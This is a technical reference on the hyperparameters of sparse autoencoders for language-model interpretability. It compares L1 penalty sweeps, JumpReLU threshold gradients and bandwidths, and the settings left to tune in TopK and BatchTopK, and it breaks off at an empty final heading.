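Gao and colleagues ran the largest documented sweeps of L1 penalties in a paper that argued for replacing them. They compared TopK on GPT-2 small with three other designs: the ordinary L1 design with ReLU, the Gated SAE, and ProLU, a ReLU variant with a learned threshold. For ReLU, they tried twenty combinations of λ and learning rate at each of two resampling periods, 12,500 and 25,000 steps, for a total of forty. For ProLU, they tried two substitute gradients.

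They list the values they tried but do not state that they ran every combination, which the table assumes they did. The token counts are also ambiguous. The ReLU runs lasted "8 epochs of 6.4 billion tokens". An epoch is normally one pass through the data, so this could mean eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens, or 51.2 billion per run, but it could also mean 6.4 billion per run in total. The other two designs had six epochs.

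| Design | Values of λ | Learning rates | Other options | Combinations | Tokens if each epoch has 6.4 billion | Tokens if each run has 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 4 | 2 resampling periods | 40 | 2.05 trillion | 0.26 trillion |
| Gated | 5 | 3 | none | 15 | 0.58 trillion | 0.10 trillion |
| ProLU | 6 | 3 | 2 gradients | 36 | 1.38 trillion | 0.23 trillion |

The larger figures are more likely to be correct. At 131,072 tokens per step, 6.4 billion tokens last about 49,000 steps, but four resamplings 12,500 steps apart would need at least 50,000. A run of 51.2 billion tokens has about 390,000 steps, which is more than enough for either resampling period.

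Even the larger total may be too low, because the grids cover a single width and the comparison covered several. But these runs were baselines, which Gao and colleagues had to tune carefully because a poorly tuned baseline would have made TopK look better than it was. An ordinary user doesn't need to tune three rival designs or train each SAE on 51.2 billion tokens, which is 256 times the length of the runs in Karvonen's six-SAE example. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used similar sweeps but replaced resampling with a warm-up of λ, which would cut the ReLU grid back to twenty combinations.

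### Comparing methods at the same L0

A comparison of two designs is fair only if their SAEs are equally sparse. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs whose L0 differed by up to a factor of two, and a commenter objected that such a gap makes a huge difference to reconstruction. Anthropic's results for the one-layer model support the objection, since the normalised error doubled from 0.066 to 0.131 as L0 fell from 39 to 20.

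Hitting an exact L0 with a penalty could take many attempts, so Gao and colleagues interpolated to an L0 of 128. They plotted error against L0 on logarithmic axes and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. Applied to Anthropic's two runs, this method gives an error of about 0.081 at an L0 of 32. A straight line on ordinary axes gives 0.089, about 11% more. Anthropic was generally excited by a change to its recipe that consistently lowered the loss by 1%. With points this far apart, the choice of interpolation could therefore easily hide a real improvement or create a false one. More closely spaced runs would reduce the problem, but each would require training another SAE.

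Interpolation also fails unless there are runs on both sides of the target L0. With one of the two ProLU gradients, six values of λ spanning a 40-fold range produced only SAEs with an L0 below 25, so interpolation could not give an estimate at 128.

### What users have spent, and what they got for it

*InterPLM* (2024), a study of a small protein model with 8 million parameters, is an example of an ordinary user's search. For each of six layers, Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs with different learning rates and values of λ, then kept the one whose latents best matched known protein features. Each run processed about a billion tokens. The 120 SAEs took about 19 times as much compute as the six they kept would have taken alone, counting operations as in the six-SAE example and assuming that all runs shared their activations. At Karvonen's speed and price, the whole search would take about 30 hours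 and cost $6. The true price was probably higher, though still low, because small matrices use a chip less efficiently.

Simon and Zou would still have needed a search if they had tuned k instead of λ, because they had no target L0 and chose among finished SAEs by their usefulness. A TopK SAE also needs a learning rate, which they varied by a factor of 10,000, while their values of λ differed by less than a factor of three. Anthropic also chose λ by how useful the resulting latents were, because losses computed with different values of λ are not comparable. Tuning λ therefore requires a separate evaluation, whereas a learning rate can be judged by the final loss.

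Tuning takes more compute at larger scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that their preliminary experiments used twice as much compute as the experiments in their paper, where single runs lasted 7 to 47 hours. Only part of that preliminary compute went to tuning penalties, because they were also developing a new design.

Most λ sweeps arguably produce something useful, because each value gives an SAE at a different sparsity and researchers often want several. Anthropic's three runs per site, for example, gave three usable SAEs. In the ReLU grid of Gao and colleagues, the best run for each λ would give five SAEs along the frontier, and the other 35 combinations would serve only to choose a learning rate and a resampling period. This argument is weaker when runs miss the useful sparsity range, as with Prasanth K's L0 of 7,941, or when most of the latents die.

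One run can sometimes replace the sweep. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and then keeping only its largest activations was sometimes better than training another SAE with a higher penalty to reach a similar L0.

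## Why is JumpReLU hard to train?

A JumpReLU SAE avoids shrinkage by penalising the number of active latents. That number has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly and training needs a workaround. The workaround adds hyperparameters, and users disagree about how hard they are to tune.

### Why the threshold has no gradient

Gradient descent changes each parameter by a small amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the earlier example, the encoder computed values of 3, 0.2, 2 and −0.5 for four latents. With a threshold θ of 0.5, only the 3 and the 2 pass. Raising θ to 0.6 or lowering it to 0.4 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, so the loss stays the same. The loss changes only when θ crosses one of the values, and then it jumps. Its slope with respect to θ is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps,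 where it is undefined.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got around this by considering the average loss over all tokens. Each token has its jumps in different places, so the average is a smooth curve. For one latent, the slope of that curve is

slope = (average of I where z = θ, minus λ) × p(θ)

I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

Here z is the value the encoder computes for the latent, d is the latent's direction, and p(θ) is the density of z values around θ. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on tokens where z was just above θ. On each of those tokens, the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction loss rises by about I.

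Suppose the latent's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, and z is always the best value for reconstruction. Switching the latent off at the threshold then adds θ² to the reconstruction loss, so the slope is (θ² − λ) × p(θ), which is zero when θ = √λ. With λ = 0.16, training should move the threshold to 0.4. An L1 penalty with the same λ would set values below 0.08 to zero and subtract 0.08 from all the others.

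### Which activations supply a gradient

Nobody knows p(θ) in advance, so training has to estimate it from each batch. Very few values of z will be exactly equal to θ, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use those that lie within half a bandwidth of it:

estimated slope = sum of (I − λ) over tokens with |z − θ| < ε/2, divided by (N × ε)

N is the number of tokens in the batch. In code, the straight-through estimator produces this sum by replacing two derivatives. Inside the window, it sets the derivative with respect to θ to −θ/ε for the latent's output and to −1/ε for the count. Outside the window, both derivatives are zero.

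An invented batch of eight tokens shows how much ε matters. The latent's values z are 0.02, 0.12, 0.49, 0.504, 0.58, 0.64, 0.69 and 2, with θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.16. The best threshold is 0.4, so training should lower θ. When z is below θ, the latent is off and I = 2θz, which equals z because θ = 0.5. When z is above θ, the reconstruction is exact and I is zero.

| Bandwidth ε | Window | Values inside | Estimated slope | Effect on θ |
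|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | none | 0 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.504 | −2.0 | raises it |
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.49, 0.504 | +0.21 | lowers it |
| 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.49, 0.504, 0.58, 0.64, 0.69 | −0.10 | raises it |

Only a bandwidth of 0.1 moves θ in the right direction. With ε = 0.01, the estimate depends on a single value that happens to lie above the threshold. This noise should average out over many batches. With ε = 0.4, the values 0.58, 0.64 and 0.69 count as if they were about to be switched off, although a small rise in θ would not affect them. Each one counts as reducing the sparsity penalty by λ with no loss of accuracy. If values above the threshold are generally more common in the window than values below it, more batches won't correct this error.

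Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that their gradient estimator is a form of kernel density estimation, a statistical method for estimating how common values near a given point are. The method counts the sample values in a window around the point, then divides by the sample size and the width of the window, which here is ε. The estimator therefore has the method's usual trade-off, in which too narrow a window makes the gradient noisy and too wide a window makes it biased. The shape of the window matters much less. Several other shapes, including a triangle and a bell curve, gave similar results in runs of 2 billion tokens on one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

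### One bandwidth for every latent

Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept ε and found that 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites, provided they first rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. They do not list the values they tried or how many runs the sweep took. They also started every threshold at 0.001, and report that both settings worked for models ranging from a single layer up to Gemma 2 9B. They still list having to choose ε and the initial threshold as a limitation of the design, and suggest that methods from the statistics literature could choose ε automatically.

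In the discussion under the announcement *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, the developers said that a constant bandwidth is probably too narrow for some features and too wide for others. They suspected that a separate bandwidth for each latent would improve results but would need a reliable way to adapt the bandwidths during training. They also said that with a bandwidth of 0.001 and 4,096 tokens per batch, hardly any activations fall inside the window, even for the most frequent features.

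A rough calculation shows how few values land in the window. If 50 perpendicular latents of equal strength made up a vector of length 1, each would have a value of about 0.14. Suppose one latent is positive on 1% of tokens, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.28. It is then positive about 41 times per batch, but one of those values lands in the window only about once every seven batches. For a latent that is positive on one token in 10,000, a value lands there about once every 700 batches. This rarer latent would get nearly 3,000 gradients from the window in a run of 8 billion tokens, but only about 44 in a run of 123 million.

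The developers argue that training works anyway because the penalty matters mainly for frequent features and each step moves the threshold so little that the noise averages out. They tried to reduce the noise with larger batches and momentum, which blends each adjustment with earlier ones. Neither helped much when the total number of tokens stayed the same.

The original recipe left few dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss, so users don't have to choose settings for either. It also avoids the partial sorting TopK needs to find the largest values. However, because the sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder learn just to reconstruct, L0 can fall only as fast as the thresholds learn.

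### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a different way to train JumpReLU SAEs. It keeps the learned thresholds and the window but changes the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S × sum of tanh(c × fᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖) + λ_P × sum of max(0, θᵢ − fᵢ) × ‖dᵢ‖

As before, fᵢ is a latent's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The first term is the usual reconstruction loss.

**The tanh penalty.** Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second term smoothly approximates a count. The table compares it with an L1 penalty for a direction of length 1 and the recommended c of 4. The slope shows how hard each penalty pushes the activation down, before the penalty's weight is applied.

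| Activation | tanh penalty | Slope of tanh penalty | L1 penalty | Slope of L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 3 | 1 |

The penalty pushes weak activations strongly towards zero but barely pushes strong ones. This should avoid most of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, while still providing a gradient, which a plain count of active features does not.

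The third term of the loss, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies only to inactive latents. It grows with the gap between a latent's threshold and its activation, so even a dead latent gets a gradient on every token. Anthropic found it extremely helpful for reducing the number of dead latents. Its weight λ_P is only 0.000003 because nearly all latents are inactive on any given token, and their penalties add up.

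Anthropic also passes gradients from the straight-through estimator to every parameter of the SAE, so the encoder can learn to make a latent fire less often even if its threshold doesn't rise. The developers of the original recipe tried substitute gradients for the other parameters too, but this worked less well than using them only for the thresholds. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the penalties are different, but they suggest that users should be careful about combining parts of the two recipes.

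The remaining values are a bandwidth of 2 and a λ_S that rises from zero to around 10 or 20 over the whole of training. Anthropic also sets the encoder's biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start, which it considers important for avoiding dead latents. The initial threshold is ambiguous. Anthropic's formulas define t as the logarithm of the threshold, and its text sets t to 0.1, which would make the threshold about 1.1. But Decode Research, whose SAELens library includes the recipe, sets the threshold itself to 0.1 in its example. Following the formulas therefore gives an initial threshold about eleven times as high as copying the example does.

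An L1 SAE needs two settings, λ and a warm-up length. The original JumpReLU recipe adds ε and the initial threshold, for a total of four. Anthropic's version also adds c, λ_P and the number of latents active at the start, bringing the total to seven. The first table in this reference lists four for TopK. Anthropic also specifies a learning rate that falls to zero over the last 20% of training and a limit on gradient size. As with its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic had not tested every choice separately.

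Google DeepMind has also changed its own training recipe. In the original experiments, JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire very often, and an aggressive version eliminated all latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. They also replaced the penalty on the number of active latents with one that pushes L0 toward a chosen value, and extended the warm-up of λ from 10,000 to 50,000 steps.

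### What users report

One developer who worked on adding Anthropic's recipe to SAELens has described using both it and the original recipe. With the original, training took about 2 billion tokens. L0 barely fell for most of the run, and raising the penalty weight seemed to have no effect until at least a billion tokens in. The developer never got it to work on small artificial datasets. With Anthropic's recipe, L0 responded to the penalty weight as it does in an L1 SAE, and training needed far fewer tokens. Training also worked without trouble on the artificial datasets.

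This is one practitioner's experience, without a controlled comparison of training speeds. Decode Research gives similar advice in its documentation. It recommends at least 2 billion tokens for the original recipe, and a larger bandwidth, and possibly a higher initial threshold, if L0 has not fallen by the end. Both accounts come from people working on the same library, so they are hardly independent evidence. A user who follows this advice may learn that a run has failed only after paying for all of it. At the speed and price of Karvonen's six-SAE example, training six SAEs on 2 billion tokens instead of 200 million would take about 60 hours and cost $12.

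The delay may occur because the thresholds can only change slowly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of each threshold with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps the average adjustment per step at or below roughly the learning rate, which they set to 0.00007. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 means increasing its logarithm by 3.9, which takes at least 56,000 steps, or about 230 million tokens. Noisy gradients would slow this further, so a delay of a billion tokens is plausible.

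*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives independent evidence that thresholds learn slowly. It used JumpReLU in an adapter, a small network added to a language model to steer it through sparse features. The thresholds trained effectively only at learning rates about a thousand times higher than the highest that worked for the adapter's other weights. The researchers therefore needed two learning rates, which adds another setting. They also had to keep the thresholds at 32-bit precision, perhaps because rounding at lower precision erased small adjustments. An adapter has a different training objective from an SAE, so the factor of a thousand may not apply to SAEs.

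Anthropic's recipe does not suit every purpose either. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) used it for most of its JumpReLU SAEs. But the recipe starts at a high L0 and lowers it gradually, and when L0 stayed at around half the length of the activation vector for a long time, the latents' directions tended to drift away from the part of the space that the activations occupy, which weakened the paper's proposed training method. For runs with that method, the researchers set the encoder's biases to zero and kept λ fixed from the start, so that L0 was low early on. This meant giving up the long warm-up and the initialisation that Anthropic considers important for preventing dead latents.

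*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls the lack of an explicit L0 setting a major drawback of JumpReLU compared with TopK and BatchTopK, because reaching a particular L0 takes costly tuning. The setting being tuned is λ, so a better bandwidth would not remove this cost. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried a penalty based on a target L0, and on one layer of Gemma 2 9B the resulting L0 values were close to their targets.

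Large projects seem to have had less trouble. McDougall and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.001 for all their SAEs, on models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* used the same bandwidth for three Qwen3 models, with a learning rate almost three times as high as the original and batches five times as large. All of its SAEs shared one set of hyperparameters, and most reconstructed the activations well. But the wider SAEs for the attention output of layer 2 in the smallest model did poorly at both levels of sparsity. The researchers suggest that a larger dictionary caused features to split and made training harder at this layer. The shared hyperparameters might also have contributed, but the researchers did not test that.

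These successes are consistent with the complaints from SAELens. Google DeepMind typically trains JumpReLU SAEs on 4 billion tokens or more, so it would have met a minimum of 2 billion. A user who can train on only 200 million tokens would fall far short of that minimum.

### Settings depend on the scale of the data

The published bandwidths range from 0.001 to 2. Much of this difference comes from how each project scales its activations, because the bandwidth and the threshold, like λ, have to grow with the activations.

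The table lists each setting divided by the approximate average length of an activation vector, so that the recipes can be compared. Anthropic's rescaling makes this length the square root of the number of entries in the vector, and SAELens does the same in its JumpReLU examples. For Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, the length would be 48. The synthetic vectors of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have 768 entries and an average length of 28, which is almost exactly the square root of 768.

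| Recipe | Vector length | ε | Initial θ | ε / length | Initial θ / length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| McDougall and colleagues | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Anthropic, following its formulas | 48 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Decode Research, Anthropic's loss | 48 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Decode Research, original loss | 48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
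| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 28 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Copying a bandwidth from one scale to another can easily ruin a run. If a user applied the original bandwidth of 0.001 to vectors of length 48, the window would be 48 times too narrow, and the thresholds would get a gradient about one forty-eighth as often. With Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 on vectors of length 1, the window would extend one unit to either side of the threshold. Nearly every activation would fall inside it, including many far from the threshold, and the gradient would be badly biased.

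Anthropic's bandwidth is 2,000 times the original. A factor of 48 comes from how the data is scaled, and the remaining factor of about 42 is a difference between the recipes. A wide window may do less harm in Anthropic's version, where the encoder also learns to be sparse and sparsity depends less on the thresholds.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), which compares several SAE designs, likewise describes training as highly sensitive to hyperparameters because of such differences in scale. It starts its JumpReLU thresholds at 0.5, but reusing that value would also require matching the scale of the data.

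The table may also partly explain the trouble with the original recipe in SAELens. Relative to the data, the bandwidth and initial threshold in Decode Research's example are each about a fifth of what Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend. A user who started from this example would have had even fewer activations in the window than the original developers, who had hardly any. It is unclear which values the developer who reported the slow training used.

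Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built their benchmark on the same library, kept the original procedure but retuned it for synthetic data. With ε and the initial threshold both set to 1, their JumpReLU SAEs performed about as well as BatchTopK and had few dead latents after only 200 million samples, a tenth of the 2 billion tokens that Decode Research recommends. Their bandwidth was 36 times the original in relative terms. The faster training can't be attributed to bandwidth alone, because they also adjusted λ automatically during training and synthetic data may be easier to learn from. But their result suggests that the original loss can work in a much shorter run once someone has found a suitable bandwidth.

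## What did fixing the number of active latents remove, and what did it leave?

Gao and colleagues wrote that TopK controls sparsity directly, "simplifying tuning", and that setting L0 instead of λ makes SAEs simpler to compare and lets researchers iterate rapidly. They did not say that it ended tuning, and their appendices describe the choices of learning rate, batch size, initialisation and auxiliary loss that remain when training a TopK SAE.

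### What disappeared

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so it has no λ, no warm-up of λ and no shrinkage. It also has no need for JumpReLU's thresholds and bandwidth. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. With k = 128, 128 latents are active on each token, except in the rare cases where one of the 128 largest values is negative and the code sets it to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE without an encoder bias is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k latents pass.

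Fixing the number of active latents saved work when Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) compared SAEs with an L0 of 16, 32 and 64 on two language models in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. They set k to those numbers for TopK and BatchTopK, but for JumpReLU they had to find a penalty for each L0 on each model.

| Target L0 | Penalty for GPT-2 small | Penalty for Gemma 2 2B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
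| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 1.25 |

The ratio varies too much from row to row for the two models to differ only in the scale of their activations. A researcher who had tuned all three penalties on GPT-2 small therefore could not have converted them for Gemma by multiplying by a single factor.

The number of runs TopK saves depends on how many SAEs the researcher wants. Gao and colleagues used five values of λ and four learning rates for their L1 baseline. To get one good SAE at an L0 of 64, a researcher might have to run all 20 combinations with L1, but only the four learning rates with TopK. But a researcher who wants five levels of sparsity, each with its own best learning rate, needs 20 runs with either design. With TopK, the researcher also has to choose k, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) presents evidence that k can have a correct value.

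### The auxiliary loss and its three settings

In a TopK SAE, a latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss on that token. A latent that never reaches the top k gets none at all and stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that two measures together prevented most of this. They started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, which involves no number to tune, and they added an auxiliary loss:

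e = x − x̂

ê = Dz

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the part of the activation vector that the active latents did not reconstruct. The vector z contains the encoder's values for the highest-valued dead latents and is zero everywhere else. The loss therefore trains dead latents to reconstruct e.

In the example from the first section, the reconstruction missed e = (0.1, 0). Suppose the SAE has a dead fifth latent with direction (0.8, −0.6) and an encoder value of 0.05. Then ê = (0.04, −0.03) and L_aux = 0.0045. Raising the value to 0.08 would lower the loss to 0.0036, and turning the direction towards (1, 0) would lower it further. Many such adjustments can make the latent useful enough to enter the top k on some tokens.

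The auxiliary loss has three settings: the number of dead latents it uses, its weight α, and the limit after which a latent counts as dead. Gao and colleagues set the first to a power of two close to half the length of the activation vector.

They found that training was generally not extremely sensitive to the number of dead latents or the weight, but this does not cover the third setting.

Later users have mostly copied Gao and colleagues' values or changed them freely. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) keeps the weight and the 10-million limit but uses 256 dead latents. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses very different values, which also differ between toy models and real networks. He and colleagues left out the auxiliary loss because dead latents were rarely a problem in their SAEs.

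| Source | Dead latents used | Weight α | Limit before a latent counts as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 512 for GPT-2 small | 1/32 | 10 million tokens |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 256 | 1/32 | 10 million vectors |
| *Superposition disentanglement*, toy models | All | 0.1 | 1 step, or 1,024 vectors |
| *Superposition disentanglement*, real networks | All | 0.0001 | 32 steps, or about 33,000 vectors |
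| He and colleagues | None | None | None |

The weights are not strictly comparable, since they depend on how each project scales its two losses, but a range this wide fits the finding that the exact values matter little. One reason may be that there are often almost no dead latents for the auxiliary loss to act on. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports no more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 in any run at any recorded checkpoint. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso automatically weaken the auxiliary loss when few latents are dead. They use at most half as many dead latents as the vector has entries, a limit of 384 for their synthetic data. If only 38 latents are dead, the loss has about a tenth of its full strength.

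He and colleagues left out the auxiliary loss but still used a schedule for the number of active latents. When they kept k fixed throughout training, some latents did not fire until halfway through. They therefore started with as many active latents as the activation vector has entries and lowered the number to k over the first 10% of training. They compare this schedule to the warm-up of an L1 coefficient, so at least one setting that TopK was supposed to remove remained in another form.

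### Where the default settings fail

Most of this evidence comes from language models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same width, sparsity and sweep of learning rates on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. For every language model, they could train an SAE with no dead latents. For many of the protein and image models, more than half the latents were dead even with the best learning rate. For AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, 72% were dead.

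They trace the problem to entries of the activation vector that have a large and nearly constant value on every input. If μ is the average activation vector and w is a latent's encoder direction, the encoder's value at the start of training is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first term is the same for every input. If it is much larger than the second, the same few latents win the competition for the top k every time, and the rest are dead before training begins. Simon and colleagues measure the severity with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Their estimate of the share of latents that are dead at the start is

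Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a check of 100,000 inputs. For k = 64 and a width of 8,192, t is 2.42. The calculated share of dead latents is then 84% for a γ of 3 and 98% for a γ of 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. The measured share at the start of training on AlphaFold3 was also 98%.

The auxiliary loss can't revive all of these latents. It ignores negative encoder values, so a latent whose value is negative on every input gets no gradient from it. Such a latent can recover only if the SAE's bias b learns the average vector, which is very slow when γ is high. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without the auxiliary loss and about 25% with it. When Simon and colleagues instead started b at the centre of the activations, almost none were dead.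 This also made the number of dead latents much less sensitive to the learning rate.

Gao and colleagues already started b at the geometric median of a sample of activations, as Simon and colleagues recommend, so their finding that the auxiliary settings hardly matter may depend partly on this step. A user who copies the three settings but starts b at zero could get a much worse result on a model with a high γ. The risk seems smaller on language models, since He and colleagues started b at zero and had few dead latents.

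Starting b at the centre doesn't always work either. On the genomic model Evo1, whose activations vary almost entirely along four directions, about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Simon and colleagues had to rescale the activations so that they varied equally in every direction. Researchers working with unusual models therefore have to choose how to prepare the data, but γ and the spread of the activations can guide that choice before they train any SAE.

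### How the learning rate depends on width

The learning rate is probably the most important setting that still has to be tuned with TopK. In sweeps of small SAEs, Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to 1/√n.

Their widest SAE had about 16 million latents, 128 times as many as one with 131,072. The learning rate has to fall by the square root of that ratio, about 11.3, so a rate of 0.0001 would become about 0.000009. Keeping the original rate at the larger width could easily make the run fail.

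In one published sweep, Gao and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each of six widths, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The 42 runs add up to about 95 billion tokens, more than twice the 40 billion they used to train the SAE with 16 million latents. But narrow SAEs need much less compute per token. Even if all 42 SAEs had 65,536 latents, the sweep would have taken less than 1% of the large run's SAE compute, assuming activation vectors of the same length. Sweeping learning rates at 16 million latents would have required another run of that size for each additional rate.

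The search also included very extensive small-scale ablations before the large run. The developers changed one part of the recipe at a time, and TopK consistently beat the alternatives they tried. By the time they launched the large run, they had worked out how to scale all the relevant hyperparameters. Users who adopt the recipe benefit from that search without having to repeat it.

Extrapolating the learning rate avoids expensive runs but can give the wrong value. Gao and colleagues describe their individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates. If the true exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the learning rate should fall by a factor of 7 between the two widths, and the 1/√n rule would set it too low by a factor of about 1.6.

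The best learning rate also depends on the goal of training. It was about four times lower for training until the error stops improving than for reaching the lowest error with a fixed amount of compute. Across layers and sites in GPT-2 small, it varied by less than a factor of two. One learning rate may therefore be good enough for a suite of SAEs if they have the same width and are trained for the same goal.

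Wider SAEs also need longer training runs. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, so an SAE with 128 times as many latents needs about 23 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their widest SAE to convergence. They also had to limit the size of the gradients to keep their GPT-4 runs stable at higher learning rates, which was not necessary for their GPT-2 runs.

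People training narrower SAEs often skip the learning-rate search. Bussmann et al. used a learning rate of 0.0003 for widths from 3,072 to 24,576, although the 1/√n rule would lower it by a factor of 2.8 over that range. He et al. used 0.0008 for SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, although the rule would halve it between those widths. Both suites trained successfully, but some of their SAEs may be slightly worse than they would have been with a tuned rate. Findings on the learning-rate schedule conflict. He et al. found that lowering the rate at the end of training helped significantly, whereas Gao et al. tried several such schedules and found no consistent reduction in the tokens needed for convergence.

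TopK removed the search for λ but left the search for a learning rate, which earlier sparse autoencoders also needed. Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread also sets the learning rate and the number of training steps from scaling laws, with 0.0002 as a reasonable default learning rate.

### Why an SAE trained at one k does worse at a larger one

A researcher can change k after training, since it is only a number in the activation function. If this worked well, one SAE could serve every level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that the error kept falling as k rose slightly above its training value, but became substantially worse as k rose further. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k.

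The running example shows how this can happen. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the values 3 and 2 and reconstructs x = (4.3, 1.6) as (4.2, 1.6), with an error of 0.01. With k = 3, it also keeps the 0.2, whose direction is (0, 1), so the reconstruction becomes (4.2, 1.8) and the error rises to 0.05.

Training with k = 2 set the 0.2 to zero on this token, so the reconstruction loss never pushed it towards a useful value. In trained SAEs, the value just below the cut is usually still well above zero. Adding a few such latents can help if they happen to point towards what the reconstruction is missing, but adding many puts a growing number of untrained values into a reconstruction that was already nearly complete.

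The developers recommended training a separate SAE for each k. They also tried training one SAE with several values of k at once, which fixed the problem but gave a slightly worse result at the original k.

### What BatchTopK adds

TopK uses the same number of latents, k, on every token, which Gao and colleagues themselves considered probably suboptimal. BatchTopK instead sets the limit for the whole batch, keeping the B × k largest values across all B tokens.

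Suppose a batch has two tokens and k = 2. The encoder's positive values are 3, 2 and 0.2 on the first token and 5, 2.5, 2.2 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 3 and 2 on the first token and 5 and 2.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 3, 2.5 and 2.2, so the first token gets one latent and the second gets three. In one SAE trained by Bussmann and colleagues, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

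BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three levels of sparsity, but it did less damage to the language model's predictions only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues do not estimate how much compute the JumpReLU sweeps that BatchTopK avoids would take.

A new difficulty is that the latents active on one token depend on the other tokens in the batch. In the example, the first token loses its value of 2 only because the second token has larger ones. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch limit with a fixed threshold:

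θ = average over batches of the smallest value kept

In the example, the smallest value kept is 2.2. Averaging this minimum over many batches gives a stable threshold, and the SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for every latent. Decode Research's library saves BatchTopK SAEs in this form automatically.

The threshold adds a small setting, the number of batches to average over. The library documented by the Kempner Institute instead keeps a running average during training, with a default momentum of 0.9. Neither choice should need a sweep, since a researcher can re-estimate the threshold from a few batches without retraining the SAE. However, L0 is no longer guaranteed to stay at k. If a new text produces larger activations than the training text, more latents will pass the threshold and L0 will be higher than k.

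In BatchTopK, batch size also affects how active latents are divided among tokens. With one token per batch, BatchTopK is identical to TopK, and larger batches let it divide the latents more freely. The post that introduced the design, *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, lists the effect of batch size as a question for further work. It also suggests improving the auxiliary loss, which the developers copied unchanged from TopK to keep the comparison fair. BatchTopK therefore has the same three auxiliary settings as TopK.

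The meaning of k can differ between libraries. In the Kempner Institute's example, k is the number of active latents for the entire batch, whereas Decode Research and Bussmann et al. count them per token. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, copying k = 50 from one convention to the other would change L0 by a factor of 4,096.

BatchTopK is somewhat less tied to its training k than TopK. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that a BatchTopK SAE kept improving as the number of active latents was raised from 128 to as many as 512. The paper's explanation is that training already exposes the SAE to tokens with many different numbers of active latents. This flexibility helps only at L0 values that researchers rarely use.

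### Adding a penalty back to TopK

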